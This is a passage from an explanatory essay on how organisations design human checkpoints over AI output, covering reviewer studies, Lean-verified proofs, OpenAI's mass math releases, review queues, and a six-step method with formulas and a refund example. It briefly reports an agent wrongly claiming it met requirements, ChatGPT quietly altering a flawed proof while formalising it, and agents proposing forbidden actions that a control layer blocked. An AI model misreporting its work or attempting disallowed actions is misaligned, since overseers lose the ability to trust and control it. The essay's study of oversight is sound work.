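| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same share of errors with both. Accuracy improved slightly, but only because they rejected fewer correct answers. They found errors about 15% faster but saved only 5% of their time over all answers. In the ten-day example, reviewers who are 5% faster raise the overall gain from 5 to about 5.3. People were also more confident when they were wrong, which could make them less likely to look again.

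The new interface marked requirements as met based on the agent's own account of its work, so reviewers saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. Reviewers may simply accept a tick, whereas a link to the right screenshot saves them time and still leaves them to draw their own conclusion. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had not looked at, such as other sources, which is hard to see from a record of its actions.

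With 12 participants and 48 judgements per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Participants could also use the web freely, so some redid the task themselves, which may have evened out the results. People probably wouldn't do that in everyday work. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, so adding an AI assistant to a checkpoint won't necessarily improve it.

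### Making the output cheaper to check

An organisation can change the process by requiring the machine to deliver output that takes less checking, rather than helping people check the same output. The most developed example is in mathematics, where proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify them.

Someone first writes the theorem as a formal statement in which every term has an exact definition. A person or an AI system then writes the proof as code. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts each step only if it follows by a fixed rule from the definitions, the basic axioms or results already accepted. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. A writer can leave a gap by inserting the word "sorry", so a complete proof must contain none. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10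 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the formal proofs of ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 contained no "sorry".

A small theorem shows what the kernel does. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. A correct proof writes

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

Lean can verify that multiplying out the right side gives the original expression, that a square is never negative, that x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, and that the product of two such numbers is not negative. If the proof instead uses p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², the first check fails, because at x = 0 that formula gives −1, but p(0) is 1.

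Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a written proof with this mistake and asked it to put the proof into Lean. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but the written argument is still wrong. A successful check therefore establishes the formal statement but does not show that any accompanying text is correct.

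People must also judge whether the formal statement expresses what they meant. If a definition accidentally contains conditions no object can meet, any claim about such objects is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Reading a page of definitions is much less work than following a hundred pages of proof, but the reader must know the subject.

Lean also doesn't establish whether a result is new or important. Scientific American reports that one of OpenAI's August results was less novel than it first appeared. Its main step combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers that OpenAI's announcement had not acknowledged.

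In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve the problem and 17 more to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Seven weeks after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

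Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper and the Lean code differ. The paper states a bound on a function that requires control of four extra derivatives of another function. The Lean version requires five, so it proves less. A bound on pressure and the argument for it also differ. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs.

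Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, however ambiguous, and doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking a single statement. AI can help with such checks. When they asked ChatGPT about the part of the paper with the four derivatives, it described the discrepancy in under three and a half minutes and gave page and line numbers. A person could then check those lines. This is one example, chosen for publication, so it doesn't show how often such answers are wrong.

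Few other fields can use formal proof as directly as software engineering. An engineer can state precisely that a program must never overwrite a certain file, and a software tool may be able to prove that it never will. Nobody has an exact formula for whether a treatment is medically necessary or whether a person is a militant. Engineers can also test code, but tests give weaker assurance than proof because they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

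### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems and fell into 372 families of related results. A typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

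If each family has one main result, about 216 had no formal proof. At three hours each, those results come to 648 hours of computing. A specialist who needed two weeks to check each one would take 432 weeks, or about nine working years. Few specialists can judge a given result, so hiring more people would help only a little.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error that invalidated its main argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found them in an internal audit, while a later Infobae article, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), cites Scientific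 American as saying experts had detected the error.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that includes only fatal errors found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, though he thought some proofs might contain serious errors. He was mainly concerned about results without a Lean proof. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve.

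Others had trouble using the papers at all. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae. Another mathematician found even reading the abstracts overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the writing was so poor that he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. But Hector Pasten, in Chile, noted that the papers he saw were better at citing other people's work.

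The release also drew strong praise. Michael Douglas of Harvard University called it the start of a new era for mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that one result, related to the Riemann hypothesis, would earn a person an immediate Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. This praise is compatible with the complaints about checking, since a collection can contain important results and still be too large for people to examine.

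OpenAI published all the manuscripts together and left readers to sort them. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suggested that it should have announced the ones with Lean proofs first. People could then have started with results whose steps a computer had already checked, and spent their time on meaning and importance. The other manuscripts could have followed as their formal proofs became ready.

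### Slowing the machine

Releasing the manuscripts in stages would have slowed the flow to readers without slowing the research. Armin Ronacher, an open-source programmer, makes the general case in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026). Writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so teams seldom had to think about limiting how much they wrote. Now OpenClaw, an open-source project, has more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. Many such requests become too outdated to merge, and their authors may have lost interest.

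Ronacher compares speeding up reviewers to building a larger bathtub to stop it from overflowing. If items keep arriving faster than people can handle them, he argues, the only remedies are backpressure, which makes the sender slow down, and load shedding, which drops some items. Pi, a project he describes, automatically closes pull requests from contributors who aren't already trusted. This protects the reviewers but also turns away good work from newcomers.

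Slowing the machine reduces output, but it also reduces the cost of delay. At 9.5 items an hour, the reviewer in the earlier example has an average of 19 items at the checkpoint, compared with four at eight items an hour. Suppose each hour of delay costs $100 per item, perhaps because customers are waiting for a repair. The longer queue then costs $1,900 an hour and the shorter one $400. Slowing the machine saves $1,500 an hour and gives up 1.5 items an hour, so it is worthwhile if those items are worth less than $1,000 each. An organisation can usually choose to drop the least valuable items.

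Waiting for review does more harm when an item loses its value quickly, as in missile defence or the repair of software flaws. Even in mathematics, delay can waste effort, because people may spend months on a problem that a machine has already solved. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about its release had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. It also asked them to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used.

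OpenAI took a slower approach three weeks after the large release. On 26 October it said its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, about the mathematical basis of particle physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private. Five physicists are to decide what to do with the proof, and they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. At ten pages a day, one of them would need 115 working days to read it. Keeping the proof private prevents another large release of unchecked text, but nobody outside the group can find an error in the meantime. Many mathematicians at a meeting in London on 29 October criticised that kind of secrecy, Hindustan Times reports.

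Ronacher has no measurements and admits he doesn't know what to do if the pace keeps rising. He considers that machines may write and review nearly everything, leaving people to "rubber stamp in the morning." His essay is most useful as a reminder that organisations can also choose how fast the machine runs, though they often treat its speed as fixed and try to save time only in the human part.

### Whether reviewers keep their skill

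A reviewer who sees one item in ten gets a tenth of the practice. Bainbridge made this point about plant operators, and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to people who oversee AI agents. They argue that using these systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires, including critical thinking, vigilance and the knowledge needed to recognise something abnormal. Beginners may be worse off than experts because they may never acquire that knowledge. In most professions, people learn to judge difficult cases by first handling many easy ones, and organisations usually automate the easy ones first.

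Poor reviews may also have a longer-term effect, because developers often train AI models on people's responses. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if reviewers approve bad work because they are tired or out of practice, that approval can become training material and reinforce the problem.

But their argument doesn't favour keeping the old checkpoint. They blame current systems for asking users to approve one prompt after another, which is what happens when people review everything. A reviewer who approves a hundred items without reading them isn't practising much. The organisation can also keep some reviewers fully occupied instead of giving all of them a little work. If ten people each examined 50 cases a day and routing leaves 50 in total, one person could still see 50. Those cases would also contain more errors, which should make the errors easier to notice if the low-prevalence effect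 applies. But that person would see few ordinary cases and might forget what they look like. Nobody else could step in if that person were away, or help if the software failed and all 500 cases needed a human decision.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers add pauses at important moments and design interfaces that help people regain an overview after looking away. They also recommend that organisations train overseers to notice their own fatigue, rotate them to protect their attention, and have them keep practising the underlying work.

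Breaks helped in the vigilance experiments, which supports rotating reviewers. Reminders to verify did not help the students in Skitka's study, so a pause that only asks for more care may not work either. Regular practice is the most direct way to address lost skill, but it takes the most reviewer time. If each reviewer spends one day in ten handling ordinary cases without software, the organisation loses 10% of its review capacity.

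### Who answers for unreviewed work

Ronacher's strongest reason for keeping people involved is that software cannot carry responsibility. He argues that as long as a person is accountable for the code, that person has to understand it and will remain the bottleneck. OpenAI's two releases show how a company can take less responsibility for its results as it releases more of them. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says of the ten August results, all with Lean proofs, that "we take responsibility for their correctness." According to Infobae, OpenAI described the October manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without a formal proof might contain errors.

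Redesigning a process can increase accountability even when it removes human steps. At Mutual Benefit Life, 19 people had each handled part of an application, and Hammer noted that responsibility blurs when work passes through many hands. After the redesign, one case manager was responsible for the whole application. Signatures don't guarantee accountability, as Cigna's batch denials showed.

When software settles most items on its own, a company can still make someone responsible for the rule that allows this. Although that person can't answer for each decision, they can answer for the error rate, the sample that people check and the decision to stop. Ronacher considers moving accountability upwards in this way but says it isn't yet clear how it would happen. This arrangement also offers little to someone whose claim the software wrongly refused and who needs a person to review it. Where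 the law gives people a right to human intervention, an organisation can't meet it just by making a manager responsible for overall results.

### Spending the savings on volume

Organisations usually use any spare capacity they have. Ronacher gives the example of the British textile industry, where faster weaving created a shortage of yarn, and faster spinning then created a shortage of fibre. The company that set out to double its pull requests ran short of reviewers.

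Even a redesign that works can greatly increase the number of errors that reach customers. In the claims example, people first review all 1,000 claims, catch 16 of the 20 errors and miss four. With a good rule, they review only 100 claims and miss about six errors, which might be acceptable for a much faster process. But the reviewers now have 90% of their time free, so the insurer may take on 10,000 claims, of which they review 1,000, as many as before. The software makes 200 errors, and the rule sends 170 of them to people, who catch 136. The other 64 reach customers, 16 times as many as when people reviewed every claim.

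The insurer also makes far more correct decisions, so the larger volume may still be worthwhile. The error rate rises only from 0.4% to 0.64% of claims. Whether the total or the percentage matters more depends on the harm. The percentage may be enough for small overpayments that the insurer can recover, but the total matters more when each additional error wrongly denies a patient cancer treatment. To keep harm at its original level, the insurer would have to cap its volume at about 625 claims with this rule, fewer than it handled before, or improve the rule or the reviewers' catch rate. It would need to track errors as well as reviewer workload to see this.

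## How to choose where a person must decide

An organisation that stops having people check everything needs a way to choose which checks to keep. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, offers a general answer in its companion report on AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The last of the report's ten principles, Principle 10, starts from the premise that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. Under this principle, people should instead decide at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. An agent that proves reliable can then work with fewer approvals.

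Bengio and colleagues also cite Singapore's governance framework for agents, which names four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. All this reflects what governments and companies already recommend or do, not experiments on what reviewers catch. It also leaves open how to find the points where a person should decide and how reliable an agent must be before it needs fewer approvals. Six steps, most based on methods older than modern AI, can help answer both questions, though nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

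### Step 1: Divide the work

A task such as "handle the complaint" is too large to assign to either a person or a machine, because it combines finding information, interpreting it, deciding and acting. The oldest well-known method for dividing such work comes from a 1951 study of the future of air traffic control by a group of psychologists under Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the group's 11 statements, which the table shortens.

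| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
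| Exercising judgment | |

Taken literally, the list means automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. Several entries on the left are now outdated, since software finds patterns in mammograms that radiologists miss. Fitts's group expected something like this and wrote that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. The group also urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines failed. It suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor people instead.

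Dekker and Woods, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, dispute the list's premise that people and computers have fixed strengths. They argue that automating one task changes what people are good at in the others. The list also ignores tasks that neither does well. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that explains which tasks organisations automate, not as instructions for engineers. Its most useful part is perhaps the underlying question of whether a person or a computer does a particular step better today, which an organisation can answer by measurement.

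A sensible division of work between a person and a machine can still fail if the person doesn't know what the machine is doing. According to the EDPS, Boeing expected MCAS, a system that automatically adjusted the 737 MAX's stabiliser, to handle a structured task while pilots dealt with unusual situations. But the pilots had inadequate training and little information about MCAS. They struggled to override it when it pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and the other in 2019.

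*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work more finely, into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An organisation can automate each to a different degree. A ten-level scale that Sheridan developed earlier with William Verplank is still widely used for the last two.

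| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request or when its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

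At a checkpoint, the most important boundary is between level 5, where the system acts only if a person approves (in the loop), and level 6, where it acts unless a person vetoes (on the loop). Level 5 suits actions where a mistake does more harm than a delay, and level 6 suits actions where a delay does more harm.

The scale describes a system's design and can miss how people use it. Cigna's batch denials were nominally at level 5, but when a doctor signs without reading, the process works more like level 7. A single scale can also suggest that more automation always means less human control. In the Swedish screening trial, software did much of the analysis, but radiologists still made every decision to recall a woman. This arrangement is easier to describe by rating four functions separately than by using one number. To choose levels, Parasuraman and colleagues first consider the effect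 on human performance, including workload, complacency and loss of skill, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

Dividing the work can also hide dangers that arise only from a combination of steps. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends a message outside the company. Each action may be harmless alone, but together they may leak data. The list of steps should therefore include any sequences that need their own check.

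### Step 2: Screen each step for harm

Engineers have a standard method for the next step, called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The US military introduced it in the late 1940s, and carmakers later adopted it widely. A team lists the ways each step can fail and gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10: severity (S), how often it is likely to occur (O), and how hard it is to detect before it does harm (D). The traditional measure of priority is their product:

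risk priority number = S × O × D

Reversibility has no separate score, but a team can include it by basing the severity score on the harm that would remain after the best available repair. Sending a draft to the wrong colleague might then score 2, while deleting the only copy of a contract might score 9.

The product can be misleading because the scores are rankings, not measured quantities. Deleting the contract might score 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 and printing the wrong date in a newsletter 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, though few people would deal with the newsletter first. A 2019 handbook from American and German car industry bodies replaced the product with tables that give severity the most weight. An organisation can get much the same effect by examining every severe failure, however low its product.

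How long an error goes unnoticed matters because software can keep repeating it. If a faulty rule affects 200 items a day and the first complaints arrive after 30 days, 6,000 items contain the error before anyone knows. For errors that show within an hour, checking afterward may be enough.

A step with a high score doesn't always need a person's approval, because there may be a way to make it less dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe a Google Cloud proposal for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them as a unit. Similarly, if the agent deletes contracts by moving them to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, a mistaken deletion is a minor error, so nobody has to approve each one.

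Firm limits on what software may do can also replace approvals, because a person doesn't need to reapply a rule that a computer can apply exactly. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype in which a separate control layer checks each agent's permissions. In 75 runs, they deliberately showed the agents tools that the agents weren't allowed to use. The agents proposed 187 forbidden actions, and the control layer refused all of them. Luo and Leon-Garcia don't present this as a security test, and a determined attacker might find a way around the limits.

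### Step 3: Refer the uncertain cases

For steps that software usually handles well, an organisation can send people only the doubtful items. In 1970 C. K. Chow, who worked on pattern recognition, published the basic rule for when a machine should decline to answer. In a simple form, it refers an item to a person when

1 − m > c / L

where m is the probability that the software's answer is right, c is the cost of a referral and L is the loss from a wrong answer. Suppose a referral costs $10 and a wrong answer costs $200. Then c / L is 5%, and the software should refer anything on which it is less than 95% confident. At 90% confidence, letting the software decide would cost $20 on average, twice as much as the referral.

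This version assumes that the person is always right. Since 2018 computer scientists have developed a more realistic approach called learning to defer, in which a model also learns from past decisions where people do better than the software. If h is the probability that the person would be right about the item, the software refers it when

h − m > c / L

Suppose the software reads two receipts with 80% confidence. One is so faded that people read such receipts correctly only 82% of the time. The other is handwritten but clear, and people would read it correctly 99% of the time. Chow's rule refers both to a person. Learning to defer refers only the handwritten one, because a gain of two percentage points on the faded one isn't worth $10. Since neither the person nor the software reads the faded receipt well, the best response may be to ask for another copy.

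Both rules fail if the software's confidence scores are inaccurate. Suppose it reports 99% confidence on 1,000 items but is right on only 90% of them. Neither rule sends any of these items to a person, because the expected loss is only 10 errors, or $2,000. The actual loss is 100 errors, or $20,000. Having a person check all 1,000 items would have cost $10,000.

Software's confidence estimates are most likely to be wrong on items unlike its training data, which are also where a person would be most useful. The EDPS gives the example of a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot, which had failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A system that hasn't detected a truck may not register any uncertainty. The EDPS adds that even a system that registers high uncertainty won't hand over control unless its designers gave it a way to do so.

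Organisations therefore need some referrals that don't depend on the software's confidence. A fixed rule can refer certain kinds of cases, such as benefit applications in which the declared income conflicts with official records, to a person. A separate program can flag unusual inputs. People can also check a random sample of the confident answers, the only one of these methods that can reveal kinds of errors nobody expected.

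Doubt about the facts is also different from doubt about what someone wants. An agent may know how to rewrite a report but not whether its user wants it shorter or more detailed. Luo and Leon-Garcia list unclear intent as a separate reason to pause, because otherwise the agent may spend hours on the wrong task.

None of these rules limits how many items reach people. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype, three sample applications asked for human review an average of 1.3, 4.3 and 9.3 times per run. A script approved every request, so the experiment provides no evidence about real reviewers. A company that ran the third application 100 times a day would have 930 reviews to do, which would take 15.5 hours at one minute each. If its reviewers can't keep up, each referral also delays everything behind it. The company can account for that delay by raising c in the formula until the referrals fit,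 or it can hire more people.

### Step 4: Put a price on the checkpoint

A checkpoint pays for itself when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that an item is wrong, d is the added catch rate, L is the loss that stopping the item avoids, and c is now the cost of checking one item. The added catch rate is the share of wrong items that the checkpoint stops and that nothing else would have stopped.

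The catch rates in the table come from Anthropic's test of dangerous commands in Claude Code. The other values are invented: one command in 1,000 is dangerous, each does $50,000 of damage, and a check takes half a minute of a developer's time at $100 an hour, or $0.83. In the last row, a rule sends people only the riskiest 5% of commands, which contain 60% of the dangerous ones.

| Checkpoint | p | d | Value per check | Cost per check |
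|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.1% | 13.6% | $6.80 | $0.83 |
| People behind a classifier | 0.1% | 0.57% | $0.28 | $0.83 |
| People behind a classifier, riskiest 5% only | 1.2% | 0.57% | $3.42 | $0.83 |

When there is no other protection, human reviewers are worth paying for even if they miss most dangerous commands. Once a classifier stops most of the danger, people add only six catches in 1,053, and having them check every command costs about three times what it saves. A good rule for sending only the riskiest commands to people makes the check worthwhile again, provided that their added catch rate is the same for those commands as it is overall.

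The result depends heavily on numbers that few organisations know well. Behind the classifier, checking every command would break even if about one in 340 were dangerous, or if the average damage were about $146,000. Anyone using the formula should therefore try several plausible values of p and L. If the answer changes, the organisation needs better data before removing the checkpoint.

The simple formula also leaves out the harm reviewers do by refusing good items. If they wrongly refuse 1% of harmless commands and each refusal wastes $20 of work, that adds about $0.20 to the cost of every check. The catch rate may also fall as errors become rarer or prompts become more frequent, so a new checkpoint can weaken the existing ones. And an average loss is a poor guide when one error could destroy the organisation. A company that can absorb a thousand losses of $50,000 over ten years might not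 survive a single loss of $50 million.

### Whether people and AI judge better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, found that people and AI together did better on average than people alone, but not better than whichever of the two was better alone. This is evidence against assuming that d is large because two judges should be better than one. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse at deciding between options and better at creating something. Combining them also tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better.

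A person who makes the final decision can overturn right answers as well as wrong ones, which may explain some of these losses. Suppose software is right about 90 of 100 items and a person reverses ten of its answers at random. On average, nine of those were right and one wrong, so the number of right answers falls from 90 to 82. The person improves the result only if they reverse more wrong answers than right ones.

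The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before current AI systems. More recent evidence is limited but broadly fits the same pattern. People added almost nothing to Anthropic's classifier. The Swedish screening trial had no group in which software worked alone, so its good result shows that AI can improve on people's work but leaves open whether people improve on AI's.

An organisation that relies on people can expect some improvement from adding software. One whose software already outperforms people should be more sceptical about adding a person. At some checkpoints, however, the person can stop items the software would let through but can't overrule its refusals. Adding a person there can't lower the share of bad items caught unless it makes the software's developers careless, but it does cause more acceptable items to be refused.

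Explanations from the software don't reliably prevent people from over-relying on it. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation simple. Bansal and colleagues (2021), whom it also cites, found that explanations could increase over-reliance.

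The order in which reviewers see information may matter more. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. The EDPS therefore suggests that reviewers record their own judgement first, where time allows. Two people reviewing the same item can also work in parallel, without seeing each other's answers. Both methods take longer, so they raise c as well as d.

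### Step 5: Separate accuracy from authority

The formula applies to checkpoints that exist to catch errors. Organisations keep other checkpoints because someone must have the authority to decide, choose between competing values or answer to the person affected. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether anyone would still want a person to decide if the software never made a factual mistake. Probably no one would want a person to read a receipt, but many people would still want a manager to decide whether to dismiss an employee, because the employee can ask the manager for reasons and hold that manager responsible.

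The time such a checkpoint takes is only one factor in whether to keep it, and sometimes the law requires one. But time still limits how many decisions people can make properly. If a manager should spend two hours on each dismissal and software proposes 40 a month, the company needs 80 hours of management time a month. If managers don't have that much time, the company should consider fewer dismissals rather than spend less time on each.

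A checkpoint meant to give a person authority over a decision serves no purpose if that person can't change it. In 2020 Ofqual, the exam regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were especially affected. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. The government abandoned the calculated grades within days of publishing the A-level results.

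Ofqual's main problem was a disputed choice in its grading rule, so having a person approve each grade would not have solved it. The algorithm relied on each school's past results, so a strong student at a historically weak school could get too low a grade. Whether preventing grade inflation justified this risk was a question of values that people needed to answer before the software calculated any grades. For such decisions, the person with authority should approve the rule and also hear individual cases that fit it badly.

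Some people would rather have an accurate machine than a fallible official, particularly if the official is prejudiced. That is a good reason to measure what officials decide. Fitts suggested that machines could monitor people. For example, software can flag when a manager treats similar cases differently, without making the decision itself.

### Step 6: Test whether the checkpoint works

Planting known errors is the most direct way to measure what share of errors a reviewer catches. Airport security uses a version called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times. The EDPS notes that it also trains screeners by giving them immediate feedback.

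The test can overstate the catch rate if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones or if reviewers learn to recognise them. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may make reviewers better at noticing them. If one real item in 1,000 is wrong and managers add nine known errors, reviewers face about ten times the normal error rate. Organisations should also make sure they can remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

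Review time is easy to record, and a very short time can show that a proper review was impossible, since nobody can read a ten-page file in two seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of a proper review, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Staff have a reason to do this once they know that managers monitor review times.

The rate at which reviewers disagree with the software is even harder to interpret. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject 50. They may have found every error, or rejected items at random and caught only two or three. If managers set a target for disagreement, reviewers will disagree more often, but not necessarily about the right items. The rate becomes more useful if a second person, who hasn't seen the software's answer or the first reviewer's, examines samples of both the disagreements and the agreements.

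Random audits measure the errors that get through the whole process. If an auditor examines n randomly chosen items and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. The highest rate r that fits this result with 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 items, r is just under 1%. In general, r is roughly 3 / n, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without an error. An organisation that wants an agent to earn its autonomy can decide beforehand what error rate it would accept and how many items must pass audit without an error before it removes an approval step.

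If an audit of 300 items finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 10,000 errors in a million decisions. If auditors catch only 80% of errors, that limit rises to about 1.2%. The audit also provides little information about small groups. If a group makes up 2% of cases, a sample of 300 includes about six of them, and finding no errors in six cases is consistent with an error rate of up to 39% for that group. The EDPS therefore recommends samples that cover different groups and more checks where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. It also notes that audits examine past decisions, so they can find harm in those decisions but not prevent it.

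### An example with refunds

In this invented example, an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day. Software proposes an answer to each, and two clerks approve every answer. A careful check costs $0.50 and takes one minute, so the clerks need 1,000 minutes a day, but they have only 960 between them.

The shop first divides the work. Software finds the order and checks its date against the returns policy, steps that need no judgement. The software then examines the customer's photos and proposes an outcome. On a typical day it proposes 900 refunds, 95 refusals and five account closures for suspected fraud.

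When the shop screens for harm, it rates the severity of an undeserved refund at 2, a wrongful refusal at 5, and closing an honest customer's account at 8. It freezes an account for 14 days before deleting anything, which makes closures easier to reverse.

For refunds, the shop estimates that clerks catch half of the wrong ones. A check is then worthwhile if the chance that the software is wrong, multiplied by half the amount of the refund, is more than $0.50. In other words, the software refers a refund when

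(1 − m) × amount > $1

The system refers a $40 refund to the clerks if its confidence is below 97.5%, and a $400 refund if its confidence is below 99.75%. Under this rule, 150 of the 900 refunds go to the clerks.

About 10% of the proposed refusals are wrong, and each wrong refusal loses the shop $120 in business. Clerks should catch 60% of these errors if they have three minutes per case and can see the customer's photos. A check is therefore worth 0.10 × 0.60 × $120 = $7.20 on average and costs $1.50, so the clerks review every refusal.

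At the shop, a named manager decides account closures instead of the formula. Closing an account amounts to accusing a customer of fraud, and the shop wants someone to take responsibility for that. The manager hears the customer's side and spends 15 minutes on each case.

| Decision | Requests a day | Human check | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund with a low expected loss | 750 | A clerk audits 20 at random, for two minutes each | 40 |
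| Refund with a higher expected loss | 150 | A clerk decides, one minute each | 150 |
| Refusal | 95 | A clerk decides, three minutes each | 285 |
| Account closure | 5 | The manager decides, 15 minutes each | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 550 |

The clerks now spend 475 of their 960 minutes on this work, so they no longer have to rush, and a busy day doesn't immediately create a backlog.

After 15 days, they have audited 300 of the refunds that nobody reviewed and found nine that were wrong, or 3%. The software's confidence scores had implied about 1%. These refunds average $30, so checking all of them would be worth about $0.45 each, slightly less than it costs. But with only nine errors, the true rate could be from about 1.4% to 5.6%, and at the upper end a check would be worth $0.84. The shop keeps auditing and, in the meantime, triples the software's estimated error rates before applying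 the rule, which sends more refunds to the clerks.

The shop also plants 20 wrongful refusals over a month, using test orders so that no real customer is delayed. The clerks overturn 12 of them. That matches the expected 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 36%. Even at that rate, each check would be worth $4.32, so the clerks keep reviewing every refusal. For account closures, the shop examines the manager's reasons, how often the manager rejects the software's proposal, and what happens when customers appeal. If the shop installs a new version of the software, it has to restart the audits, because the new version's confidence scores may not mean the same thing.
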